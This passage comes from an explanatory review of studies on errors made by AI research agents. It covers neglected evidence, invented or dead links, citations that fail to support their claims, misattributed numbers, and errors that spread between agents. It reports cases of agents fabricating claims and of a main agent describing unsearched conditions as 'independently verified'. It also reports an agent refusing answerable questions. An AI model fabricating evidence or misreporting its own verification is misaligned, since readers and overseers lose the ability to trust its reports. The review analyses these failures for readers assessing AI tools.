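No agent did best on everything. Salesforce's agent neglected the least evidence by this measure, but it misattributed the most claims and overlooked the most conditions. Zhan and colleagues suggest that it retrieves less, so it has less to neglect. OpenAI's agent addressed nearly all the conditions but had one of the highest fabrication rates. Few actions built on earlier errors, but in the Gemini and OpenAI runs, more than 57% of the errors that did spread occurred in the first third of the run.

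Users can't infer from these rates how often to expect errors, because Zhan and colleagues chose the questions to provoke them. They ran two other open-source agents on 322 questions from three existing benchmarks and kept the 25 from each with the highest average error scores. The other 25 questions in the new benchmark have no answer. Zhan and colleagues used the same scoring software to select questions and to grade the six agents, so if it wrongly finds many errors in agents' work on certain kinds of question, those questions were more likely to end up in the benchmark. The comparison between agents is more informative than the rates, but it may not hold on ordinary questions.

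### How the neglect score works

Fabrication and misattribution are simple shares of claims. Neglect is harder to score because an agent may retrieve hundreds of passages and should ignore many of them. The method has five steps:

1. Cut the retrieved pages into passages of 15 sentences and group passages with similar content into clusters.
2. Rank the clusters by their relevance to the parts of the question, with rank 1 the most relevant.
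3. Count a cluster as used if at least one of its passages supports a claim that the agent made, and as ignored otherwise.
4. Give each ignored cluster a penalty.
5. Add up the penalties and divide by the total for a worst case.

The penalty for an ignored cluster $c$ is

$$P_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c}$$

where $S_c$ is the number of passages in the cluster, $N_c$ is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent did use, and $R_c$ is the cluster's rank. An agent therefore pays most for skipping a large, highly relevant cluster while using many less relevant ones.

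Suppose the searches on the four-day week produce five clusters:

| Rank | Content of the cluster | Passages | Used? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trials in which sick leave fell | 4 | Yes | – |
| 2 | The council pilot, where it did not fall | 2 | No | 2 × 2 / 2 = 2 |
| 3 | How the trials counted absences | 3 | Yes | – |
| 4 | Results from the second year | 1 | No | 1 × 1 / 4 = 0.25 |
| 5 | General news about shorter weeks | 5 | Yes | – |

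The agent ignored the council pilot but used two lower-ranked clusters, so the penalty is 2. The second-year results add 0.25, for a total of 2.25. The worst case for an agent that uses three clusters and ignores two is to ignore the top two. Each would then have three used clusters below it, giving penalties of 4 × 3 / 1 = 12 and 2 × 3 / 2 = 3, or 15 in total. The score is the agent's penalty divided by this maximum, 2.25 / 15 = 0.15.

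The score depends more on which clusters an agent skips than on how many. If the agent had used only the top cluster and ignored the other four, its score would be zero, because no ignored cluster would rank above a used one. Something similar seems to happen with real agents. Within the most relevant quarter of clusters, Qwen ignored 85% of the larger ones and 91% of the smaller ones, more than any other agent, yet it has the second-lowest neglect score.

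The penalty also depends on how many passages describe the missed finding. If only one passage had described the council pilot, the penalty would have been 1 instead of 2, although the pilot would be just as important to the conclusion. The formula gives the least weight to a finding that appears in only one passage, even though it may be the one a reader most needs to see.

An agent can also be right to ignore a cluster. Because similar passages are grouped together, the score doesn't penalize an agent for skipping a near-copy of a passage it used, but two clusters can still make the same point in different words. An agent might also read a passage and reject it as unreliable. The score counts both cases as neglect. Two annotators checked other parts of the method by reviewing about 8,800 actions and claims from 20 runs, but the checks described don't include whether an ignored cluster belonged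 in the report.

Another problem is that companies don't release full records of their agents' runs. Zhan and colleagues reconstructed them from the web pages where the products display their progress, and checked the result against those pages. The reconstruction can contain only what the company chooses to display. Grok shows no plans, so its row has gaps. If an agent considered a passage in reasoning that the page doesn't show, and the passage supports none of the visible claims, the method counts the passage as ignored.

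### Early results and repeated evidence

Agents used far more of what they retrieved early in a run than of what they retrieved later. The neglect score rose as the run went on, even though the five most relevant pages tended to match the question better. Zhan and colleagues call this an anchor effect and suggest that agents may stop attending to new information once they have filled their working text with early findings.

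Part of this pattern has a more innocent explanation. Later searches often return more about things the agent already knows, and a careful researcher would also use fewer of those pages, since a page can match the question very well and add nothing new. Still, if the agent finds the council's evaluation late in a run, after drafting a conclusion from other trials, the pattern gives some reason to worry that it won't use the evaluation.

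The agents also used large clusters more often than small ones. In Gemini's runs, for example, used clusters contained 4.0 passages on average and ignored ones 2.5. Large clusters might be more relevant, so Zhan and colleagues compared clusters within the most relevant quarter of each run. Across the six agents, small clusters in that quarter went unused 83.6% of the time and large ones 74.4%. Every agent left small clusters unused more often, and size still weakly predicted use among clusters with almost identical relevance scores. The researchers conclude that agents prefer repeated evidence to rare evidence, and call this homogeneity bias.

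The comparison doesn't quite establish that the agent prefers repeated evidence. A cluster counts as used if any one of its passages supports a claim, so a larger cluster has more chances to be counted. Suppose every passage has an independent 10% chance of supporting something the agent writes. The agent would then ignore 90% of the clusters with one passage but only 66% of those with four ($0.9^4$), even with no preference for repetition. Controlling for relevance doesn't remove this advantage.

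Either way, if 12 articles repeat the result of one well-publicized trial and a single page reports the council pilot, the reader is more likely to see the trial in the report than the pilot.

A stronger model may not solve the problem. On 20 of the questions, Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 inside the Salesforce agent and changed nothing else. Both patterns stayed about as strong, which suggests that they come partly from how the system handles evidence. The test covered only one agent and two models that are now old, so it is weak evidence about current products.

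### Questions with no answer

Evidence can also rule an answer out, and an agent that answers anyway has failed to use it. Zhan and colleagues tested this by changing one condition, such as a date, in questions that had answers, so that no answer could meet every condition. They spent about 30 minutes on each of the 25 altered questions confirming this. The right response was to report that the question had no answer. The agents also received 25 very hard questions that did have answers.

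| Agent | Answered correctly, of 25 answerable | Refused correctly, of 25 unanswerable | All refusals, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 8 | 21 |
| Qwen | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Gemini gave an answer to every unanswerable question, and Grok to nearly all of them. Salesforce and Qwen refused most of the unanswerable questions but got none of the answerable ones right.

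Salesforce had the highest overall accuracy, at 40%, but it doesn't seem to have recognized which questions were unanswerable. It refused 20 unanswerable questions and, by subtraction, 20 answerable ones, so it refused both kinds equally often. An agent that refused every question would have scored 50%, more than any of the six agents. By the same subtraction, all seven of Gemini's refusals were on answerable questions.

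Qwen was best at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. It refused 18 unanswerable questions and 12 answerable ones, but it answered the other 13 answerable questions incorrectly. OpenAI's agent had the most even record, with seven correct answers and seven correct refusals, for a total of only 14 out of 50. These scores are slightly generous, because each agent had two attempts at every question and needed only one to be correct.

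### Evidence missing from the citations

DeepHalluBench uses software to estimate which evidence matters. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses computer logs in which the records that establish what happened are known exactly. The logs come from simulated break-ins based on published reports of real attacks. An agent starts with three leads, only one of which concerns the attack. It searches the logs and writes a report that cites individual records.

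It often takes more than one record to establish what an attacker did. One log entry might show that process 4312 created a file, while another shows which program process 4312 was, so both are needed to establish which program created the file. With all the logs available, 70.1% of the attackers' actions needed at least two records. The benchmark accepts any sufficient combination of records, and applies the same test to the available logs, the search results and the report's citations.

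The main experiment tested eleven models on ten attacks, varying which logs were available. On average, the agents' searches returned enough evidence for 44.3% of the actions that the logs could establish, but their reports cited enough evidence for only 25.0%. So for about 19% of these actions, an agent had retrieved enough evidence but did not cite enough of it.

The best model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, also failed to cite some of the evidence it obtained. With all the logs available, it obtained sufficient evidence for 80.3% of the actions and cited it for 50.8%. The much weaker MiniMax-M2 obtained sufficient evidence for 21.3% and cited it for 4.9%. GPT-6 Astra cited a far larger share of the evidence it obtained, but it obtained so much more that it failed to cite evidence for a larger number of actions.

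Some of the lost evidence came from the searches that agents had to run on their three leads before choosing any of their own. GPT-6 Astra's citations failed to support 22.5% of the actions that these searches alone could establish, and MiniMax-M2.7-HS's failed to support 82.5%.

A missing citation doesn't always mean that the report omits the finding. The agent may describe an action correctly but cite only one of the two records it needs, or put a citation in a part of the report that the main score doesn't count, such as the list of hypotheses. The agent also may not have read every record that its searches returned, just as a web agent may cite a page it never opened. However, the researchers inspected the contents of one run in detail and confirmed that the searches had returned complete evidence for five actions that the report failed to support.

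The software around the model, called a harness, affects how much of the retrieved evidence is cited. Wang, Li and colleagues ran MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses and compared the 77 cases in which all four had obtained sufficient evidence for the same action. Three of the harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, kept enough of that evidence in the citations 75.3% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the fourth, Ref-ReAct. Because the model was the same, some of the omissions could probably be avoided without a better model. When several agents share the work, evidence can also be lost as it passes between them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) offers a way to trace citation errors to the agent that introduced them.

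## Citations that lead nowhere or do not support the claim

A report can cite a source for every claim and still give the reader no way to check them. Suppose the report on the four-day week states that sick days fell by a third in the council pilot, and adds a link. The link might be dead because the model made up the address or the council deleted the page. It might open a page about the council's parking charges, or the pilot's evaluation, which says that sick days hardly changed. Readers who click will quickly notice a missing or irrelevant page, but they have to read the evaluation to discover that it contradicts the claim. Pages on the right subject that don't support the claim are the hardest defect to notice, and they were also the most common in tests from 2026.

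### Invented links and dead links

An invented link and a dead link look the same to a reader because both lead to an error message. Rao and colleagues told them apart with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Their software requested each address that a system had cited and, if the request failed, looked for an archived copy. They classified a broken link as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page must have existed and later disappeared, and as hallucinated if it had none. They didn't count 403 errors as broken links, because many sites send that code to block automated visitors.

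The two defects have different remedies. A stale link suggests that the system found a real page through an out-of-date search index. An invented link suggests that the model composed an address that merely looked right. These are the results for all ten systems on the DeepResearch Bench tasks:

| System | Links | Broken | No archived copy | Archived, now dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
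| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
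| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often than models that run a simple search (10.7% against 4.8%). The comparison includes only two agents, however, and Gemini's supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simple-search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, while Gemini's may combine parts of real addresses, but they could not inspect how either product works.

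They also describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, which is doubtful. If a real page disappears without ever having been archived, its link counts as invented. This probably happened to some of the links in the "no archived copy" column.

Broken links were more common in some subjects than others. Three models with web search produced 168,021 links in response to a second set of questions, written by experts in 32 fields. The share of links that failed ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

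### Repairing broken links

Rao and colleagues released their check as a small program called urlhealth, which labels each link as live, dead, probably hallucinated or unknown. They gave it to three models as a tool, so that a model could test its own links and replace the bad ones before finishing an answer. On 435 of the expert questions, the share of broken links fell sharply. However, the paper has two sets of figures for the corrected answers, one in the text and one in a table of outcomes, and they don't match:

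| Model | Broken before | Broken after, from the text | Dead or probably hallucinated, from the outcome table | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

The text and the table may count different sets of links, since the table covers every link a model proposed. On either count, the tool removed most of the confirmed broken links. The true share of links still broken is probably higher than both figures, because the program couldn't classify 10–20% of links. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these unclassified links in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If that rate holds for each model, it adds one or two percentage points to the share of broken links.

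A model also has to act on the tool's results. The smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. A live link also isn't necessarily a good citation. An agent could replace a dead link to the council's evaluation with a working link to the council's home page, and urlhealth would pass it.

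### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

To find out how often a working link supports its claim, someone has to compare the claim with the page. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, did this for reports by 14 models, each working as a research agent with web search. Their software split each report into sentences and paired every sentence with its citations. It then ran three pass-or-fail checks on each pair:

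1. Does the link open?
2. Is the page about the same topic as the sentence?
3. Does the page support the facts in the sentence?

An LLM judge, meaning a language model that scores another system's output, made the second and third decisions. It failed a sentence on the third check if the page contradicted the facts, didn't mention them or left the judge uncertain. Eight of the 14 models show the range:

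| Model | Link opens | Same topic | Supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-weight) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

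For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links opened. For the 11 that Onweller and colleagues class as frontier models, more than 80% of pages were on the right topic, but only 39–77% supported the facts. More than half of GPT-5.4's citations failed to support the facts, but a reader who clicked a few links could easily conclude that they were sound, because nearly every link led to a working page about the right subject.

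Citations to pages on the wrong topic were a smaller problem, and the check may exaggerate it. The judge received only 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words, so a long report whose relevant chapter comes later could be marked as off-topic.

The support figures are well below the 81–90% that Du and colleagues measured for two commercial agents in 2025, but the two studies used different scoring methods. It is also unclear how many questions each figure is based on. Onweller and colleagues report using 130, but the share of questions on which each model produced valid citations is always a whole number of thirtieths, such as 83.3% (25/30) or 96.7% (29/30). Those percentages are impossible with 130 questions, so each model may have answered only 30, or some multiple of 30.

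### Does more searching weaken the citations?

Agents that search more tend to miss less evidence, but Onweller and colleagues argue that more searching also makes citations less accurate. They ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with seven different limits on tool calls (searches and page visits), and the share of citations that supported their claims fell as the limit rose. The scores for working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92% at every limit.

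The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage, but the percentages imply a minimum. For example, the smallest number of sentence–citation pairs that can produce a score of 78.6% is 14, with 11 passing. For each limit, the table gives the smallest number of pairs that fits all three scores. The real number could be larger.

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4, supported | Fewest pairs that fit | Claude Opus 4.6, supported | Fewest pairs that fit |
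|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 14 | 80.0% | 5 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 98 | 74.4% | 39 |
| 30 | 43.0% | 135 | 69.2% | 13 |
| 50 | 38.0% | 142 | 61.2% | 49 |
| 70 | 35.5% | 107 | 61.7% | 47 |
| 100 | 37.2% | 43 | 58.7% | 46 |
| 150 | 16.7% | 120 | 57.9% | 19 |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. They suggest that as the number of sources grows, a model spreads its attention more thinly and mixes up which fact came from which page. That could well happen, but the test results could also have several more ordinary explanations, which the test can't rule out.

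The claims probably changed as agents searched more. After two tool calls, an agent has little material and can stay close to one or two source pages. After 150, it can write a long report full of specific figures and comparisons, which are harder to get right. Onweller and colleagues did not hold report length or claim difficulty constant.

The scoring may also penalize longer reports. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software credits it to every uncited sentence before it. Suppose the agent writes three sentences, saying that sick leave is expensive, that councils have tried several remedies, and that absences fell by 4% in the pilot, and then links to the pilot's evaluation. The link was meant only for the last sentence, but the software pairs it with all three, and two of those pairs may fail. An agent with more material may write more of this connecting text.

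The judge compares a sentence with one page at a time, so it can also reject a sentence that combines facts from two cited pages, even if the pages support it together. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2023 audit by judging all of a sentence's citations together. Agents that read more pages have more opportunities to combine facts from several of them in one sentence.

Cut-off text could have a similar effect. Onweller and colleagues mention the 5,000-character limit only for the topic check and don't say how much of the page the judge was given for the support check. If the same limit applied, a claim based on a figure on page 30 of an evaluation would count as unsupported. Longer searches may well turn up more documents of that length.

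Some of the samples are also small. If Claude Opus 4.6 really had only five pairs at the lowest limit, its 80% means four out of five, and one different judgment would have made it 60% or 100%, so its whole decline could be chance. GPT-5.4's fall from 79% to 17% is too large to be chance, even with 14 pairs at the start, although claims from the same report often fail together and so carry less information than separate ones. But most of that fall came between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150. Support fell by only nine points between 10 and 100 calls.

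Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied agents that run experiments and write papers about them, and found that papers from longer runs passed fewer integrity checks. The relationship disappeared once they accounted for the agent and the task, because the slower agents were also less careful. The same objection applies to Onweller and colleagues' argument that providers whose models cite more have less accurate citations, but not to their search-depth test, which compared each model with itself.

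The decline for GPT-5.4 is a good reason to check the citations in long reports more carefully. Nobody has shown that the extra searching caused the errors, so the decline is weak support for making agents search less.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

The agents that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied often made a numerical version of the same mistake, reporting real numbers from their result files that belonged to something else. The papers came from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. The annotators traced individual errors back to their origin:

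- One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its new method. The number was the standard deviation from a different run.
- A score of 0.9992 for a new method actually belonged to the baseline it was supposed to beat.
- An "average over three runs" was the result of a single run.
- A cost multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line in a log file recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

A reader of the paper would have no reason to doubt any of these numbers. Only 6 of the 53 unsupported numbers were missing from the files altogether. Even those may not be invented, because an agent could have taken them from earlier literature or calculated them without saving the results.

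The benchmark's own judge, GPT-6 Astra, found similarly loose reporting. Papers failed 52% of its checks on whether the text matched the code, but only 1% of those for results written directly into the code. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded 320.

Since the mere presence of a number proves so little, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around it. Let $C$ be the set of content words around the number in the paper, and $E$ the set of words that label a matching entry in the result files. The score for that entry is

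$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

Suppose the sentence has six content words and the entry's label has four, three of which also appear in the sentence. Together they have seven different words, and the score is $3/(\sqrt{7}\sqrt{6}) \approx 0.46$. If the label instead has 20 words and shares only one with the sentence, the score is $1/(\sqrt{25}\sqrt{6}) \approx 0.08$, below the threshold of 0.12.

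A number must also pass a decoy test. The checker repeats the calculation for up to ten nearby values, which for 0.4583 range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the number only if the true value scores higher than nearly all of these decoys, or all of them when there are ten. This guards against coincidental matches in files with thousands of similar entries.

Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, human annotators had traced 78 to the right result. But the checker certified only 23% of the numbers in the papers, and the annotators could trace more than half of those it rejected. A failed check is therefore a reason to look more closely, not evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognized 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. On claims that neither method had been tuned on, both accepted 52 numbers,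 of which 51 were correct.

The checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8–17% for each of the other seven agents. However, it could process only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers. All of these results come from one benchmark with machine-readable files, and web pages rarely label their figures as clearly.

### The KPMG report

These defects also appear in published documents, but readers usually can't tell which tool produced them. In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation from June 2026, examined the report's 45 references. GPTZero sells software that detects such errors, so it has an interest in finding them, but it published its verdict on every reference.

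Only five references accurately identified a real source. Another 28 had a wrong title, author or date but resembled a source that GPTZero could find, and 12 were too vague to match with anything. GPTZero also judged whether the 33 sources it had found supported the claims. Combining its two sets of verdicts gives this table:

| Verdict on the reference | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
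|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, while six of the 16 that GPTZero labeled hallucinations led to pages that fully supported theirs. The sample is small, and GPTZero had to guess which source some references meant. Still, checking only titles and authors would have rejected several supported claims and passed four that lacked full support.

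Many of the unsupported claims described AI agents that the source never mentioned. The reference for a claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway company was a press release from 2019, before such products were on sale. In the source for a claim about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" were human staff.

Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, a republished Financial Times story, adds responses from organizations the report described. The bank UBS called the claims about it "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways said the claim about it was "not accurate", and Transport for London called the one about it "misleading". KPMG removed the report from websites while it investigated.

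GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of AI agents at work and copied the results without checking them. The errors fit that explanation, since people rarely paraphrase the titles of nearly all their sources. But the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. The case shows that unchecked citations can damage a published report, but not how often research agents make such errors.

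### Non-existent references in published papers

Language models readily invent academic references when asked for them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models. When the user hadn't requested citations, none of 3,030 answers contained a formal one, so all the invented references came from requests to cite. Research agents can't avoid this problem, because they always have to cite. Agreement between models was a useful filter in the same study, where accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same citation. But such a filter probably favors famous papers, and it would drop a correct reference that only one model gave.

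*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of such references in real papers. The researchers examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. They looked for each title in two large academic databases, used a language model to remove non-academic items and clean up the remaining titles, and then searched Google Scholar.

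Typing errors and obscure sources left some references unmatched long before chatbots existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the rate of unmatched references before late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

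The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 non-existent references, but the data end in August, so this assumes that the trend continued for the rest of the year. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where only a tenth of the papers were checked. The excess would also include unmatched titles from any other new source, but AI use is the most likely main cause, because papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more non-existent references.

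Most of the affected papers had a few non-existent references among many real ones. The invented references are hard to catch because a reader who looks up three or four references will probably find them all. Moderators at arXiv rejected a disproportionate number of papers with invented references, but an estimated 78.8% of such references still got through. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the suspect references remained after peer review.

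The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants. Their data can't confirm this, because a reference doesn't show which tool suggested it. Authors may instead have taken that long to start asking ordinary chatbots for references.

The count also covers only titles that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real papers cited for claims they don't support are probably more common and much harder to detect. Even checking whether a title exists is becoming less reliable. Because Google Scholar lists works that other papers have cited, it now includes a growing number that nobody can trace to a real publication. An agent that looks up an invented reference there may find an entry for it.

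## Errors introduced when findings pass between agents

When several agents share the work, the agent that writes the report usually hasn't read the sources. Suppose a researcher agent reads a council's evaluation of a trial and notes for the orchestrator that sick days fell by 4% among office staff, with a link to the evaluation. When the orchestrator merges this note with six others, it may drop the link, leave out "among office staff", or put the 4% in a sentence about another trial and cite only that trial. The reader then gets a claim that is too broad or has the wrong source or none, although the researcher reported and cited it correctly.

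A citation is only a marker in the text, so it can easily end up on the wrong claim when a model combines several notes. The model has to rewrite the claims and also work out which markers belong to each new sentence. Rewriting can also change the content. In an experiment from *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), a small model repeatedly translated an English news article into Thai and back, introducing distortions over successive rounds. DeepHalluBench showed that errors can also build up within a single agent's run, but a hand-off adds the problem that the receiving agent often can't see the original text.

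### Testing each agent against its own inputs

The usual citation check compares a sentence in the finished report with the pages it cites. This can show that support is missing, but not which agent caused the problem. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues compare each agent's writing only with the text that agent received. They treat that text as accurate and properly cited, so an agent isn't blamed for errors in the text it was given.

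The study tested AI-Q from Nvidia, MS-Agent from ModelScope, and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. All three divide the work similarly. A searcher extracts or summarizes web pages, researchers turn this material into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. AI-Q also has a planner that outlines the report, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts it chapter by chapter before the orchestrator edits it.

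For each sentence that needs a citation, the software goes through five steps, with GPT-5 mini as the judge:

1. Find every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence, copied word for word. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a **hallucination**.
2. Work out which citations belong to each passage.
3. Remove the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is **reliance on uncited input**.
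4. Work out which citations belong to the sentence itself, including any in nearby sentences. If there are none, the error is **uncited output**.
5. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support it, the error is **insufficient citations**. Otherwise the sentence passes.

A searcher's word-for-word extracts get a simpler test, which asks only whether the full page supports the extract. These are real errors by AI-Q's orchestrator:

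| Error | What the orchestrator did |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Described a Japanese study of what consumers will pay for food safety, adding details that were in none of its inputs |
| Reliance on uncited input | Took an explanation of how to interpret a financial model from an uncited note, then cited a journal article for it |
| Uncited output | Repeated a statement from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter but dropped the note's citation to the letter |
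| Insufficient citations | Gave average durations for central banks' reserve holdings but cited a different document from the one in the note |

This test counts a claim as a hallucination if the orchestrator adds it without having received it, so a hallucination isn't always a fabrication. For example, the orchestrator might add a fact from its training that a researcher also read on a page but left out of the notes. In the food-safety example, the cited page did discuss some of the added details.

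### Following a sentence back to its origin

In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator wrote that an OECD survey from 2023 put infrastructure at roughly 6–7% of assets for large pension investors and about 9% for public pension reserve funds. The cited OECD document doesn't support those figures. To find out where the error began, the software first tests the orchestrator:

- A researcher's note contains the same figures, so the sentence isn't a hallucination.
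- The note cites the OECD document, so the orchestrator didn't rely on uncited input.
- The orchestrator's sentence has the same citation as the note, so no citation went missing.

The orchestrator passes, so the software moves back to the researcher that wrote the note. The researcher's search results did contain the figures, but in documents other than the OECD one, which is the only one the note cites. Once the software removes the passages from the other documents, no remaining passage supports the figures, so it records insufficient citations and assigns the error to the researcher. If the researcher had passed, the software would have moved back to the searcher and continued until it found an error or reached an original page.

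A fabricated claim can acquire a real citation as it passes between agents. In another AI-Q run, the search service summarized several pages about a new US Space Force office and added, without support from any of them, that the office would put its tracking data into shared databases. A researcher repeated the claim and attached the addresses of the pages, and the orchestrator condensed it into a sentence about "plans" to integrate the data. Both agents relayed their inputs faithfully, but the finished report cited real articles for a fabricated plan.

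Summarizing can also make a fabricated claim harder to spot. One research agent made up a procedure, including commands, for scheduling changes in the size of a computing cluster on Google's cloud, and cited Google's documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague statement that the service could set scheduled limits. A reader could have looked up the commands and found nothing, but the vaguer statement gives them much less to check.

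*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hand-off. A question about an essay included the clue that its author had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. A subagent reported a historian who matched, but the record showed no searches by the subagent, and several of the talks the subagent listed weren't clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the match, and both it and the final report described every condition as independently verified. The answer was correct, so checking only the answer would have found nothing wrong. Across the 2,790 runs collected with 2025 models, 36.9% of the successful ones contained at least one such error in the process.

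### Merging documents causes more errors than summarizing one

Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 English tasks from DeepResearch Bench and sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each task. The table gives each agent's own error rate and its share of the errors that the software traced back from the final reports:

| System | Agent | Model | Own error rate | Share of final-report errors |
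|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% | 0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summary of several pages | Tavily search service | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, extracts from one page | Tavily search service | 3.8% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
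| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summary of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, extracts from one page | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summary of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% | 0% |

Error rates were low when an agent worked on one page at a time, even with GPT-5 nano, a very small model. They were much higher for nearly every agent that combined material from several pages.

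Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The software automatically credits text from a single page to that page, so the text can't lose its citation. But AI-Q's summaries of several pages get the same automatic credit, and 62.0% of their sentences still failed, so merging seems to be harder. It is difficult to say how much harder, because the searchers use different models. MS-Agent also passes on very short pages unchanged, which may have helped its score.

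The type of error also varied by agent. Hallucinations made up 79% of the errors by AI-Q's researcher but only 31% of those by its orchestrator. In MS-Agent, they made up 92% of the researcher's errors, 78% of the reporter's and none of the orchestrator's. Hirsch and colleagues think the orchestrators' shares are lower probably because both orchestrators use stronger models. TrajectoryKit fits that explanation, since it uses one small model throughout and hallucinations are the most common error at every stage.

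However, the comparison isn't controlled, and MS-Agent's figures could have other explanations. Its orchestrator only edits a finished draft, so it has fewer chances to introduce fabricated claims. Its researchers list sources for a whole note, and the software treats each sentence as citing every source on the list, so it can almost never detect a missing citation in the notes. Running the same system with different models in each role would separate these effects.

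### Why an agent with few errors can cause most of the final ones

Citation recall for the final reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator, although the orchestrator's error rate of 30.9% was less than half the researcher's.

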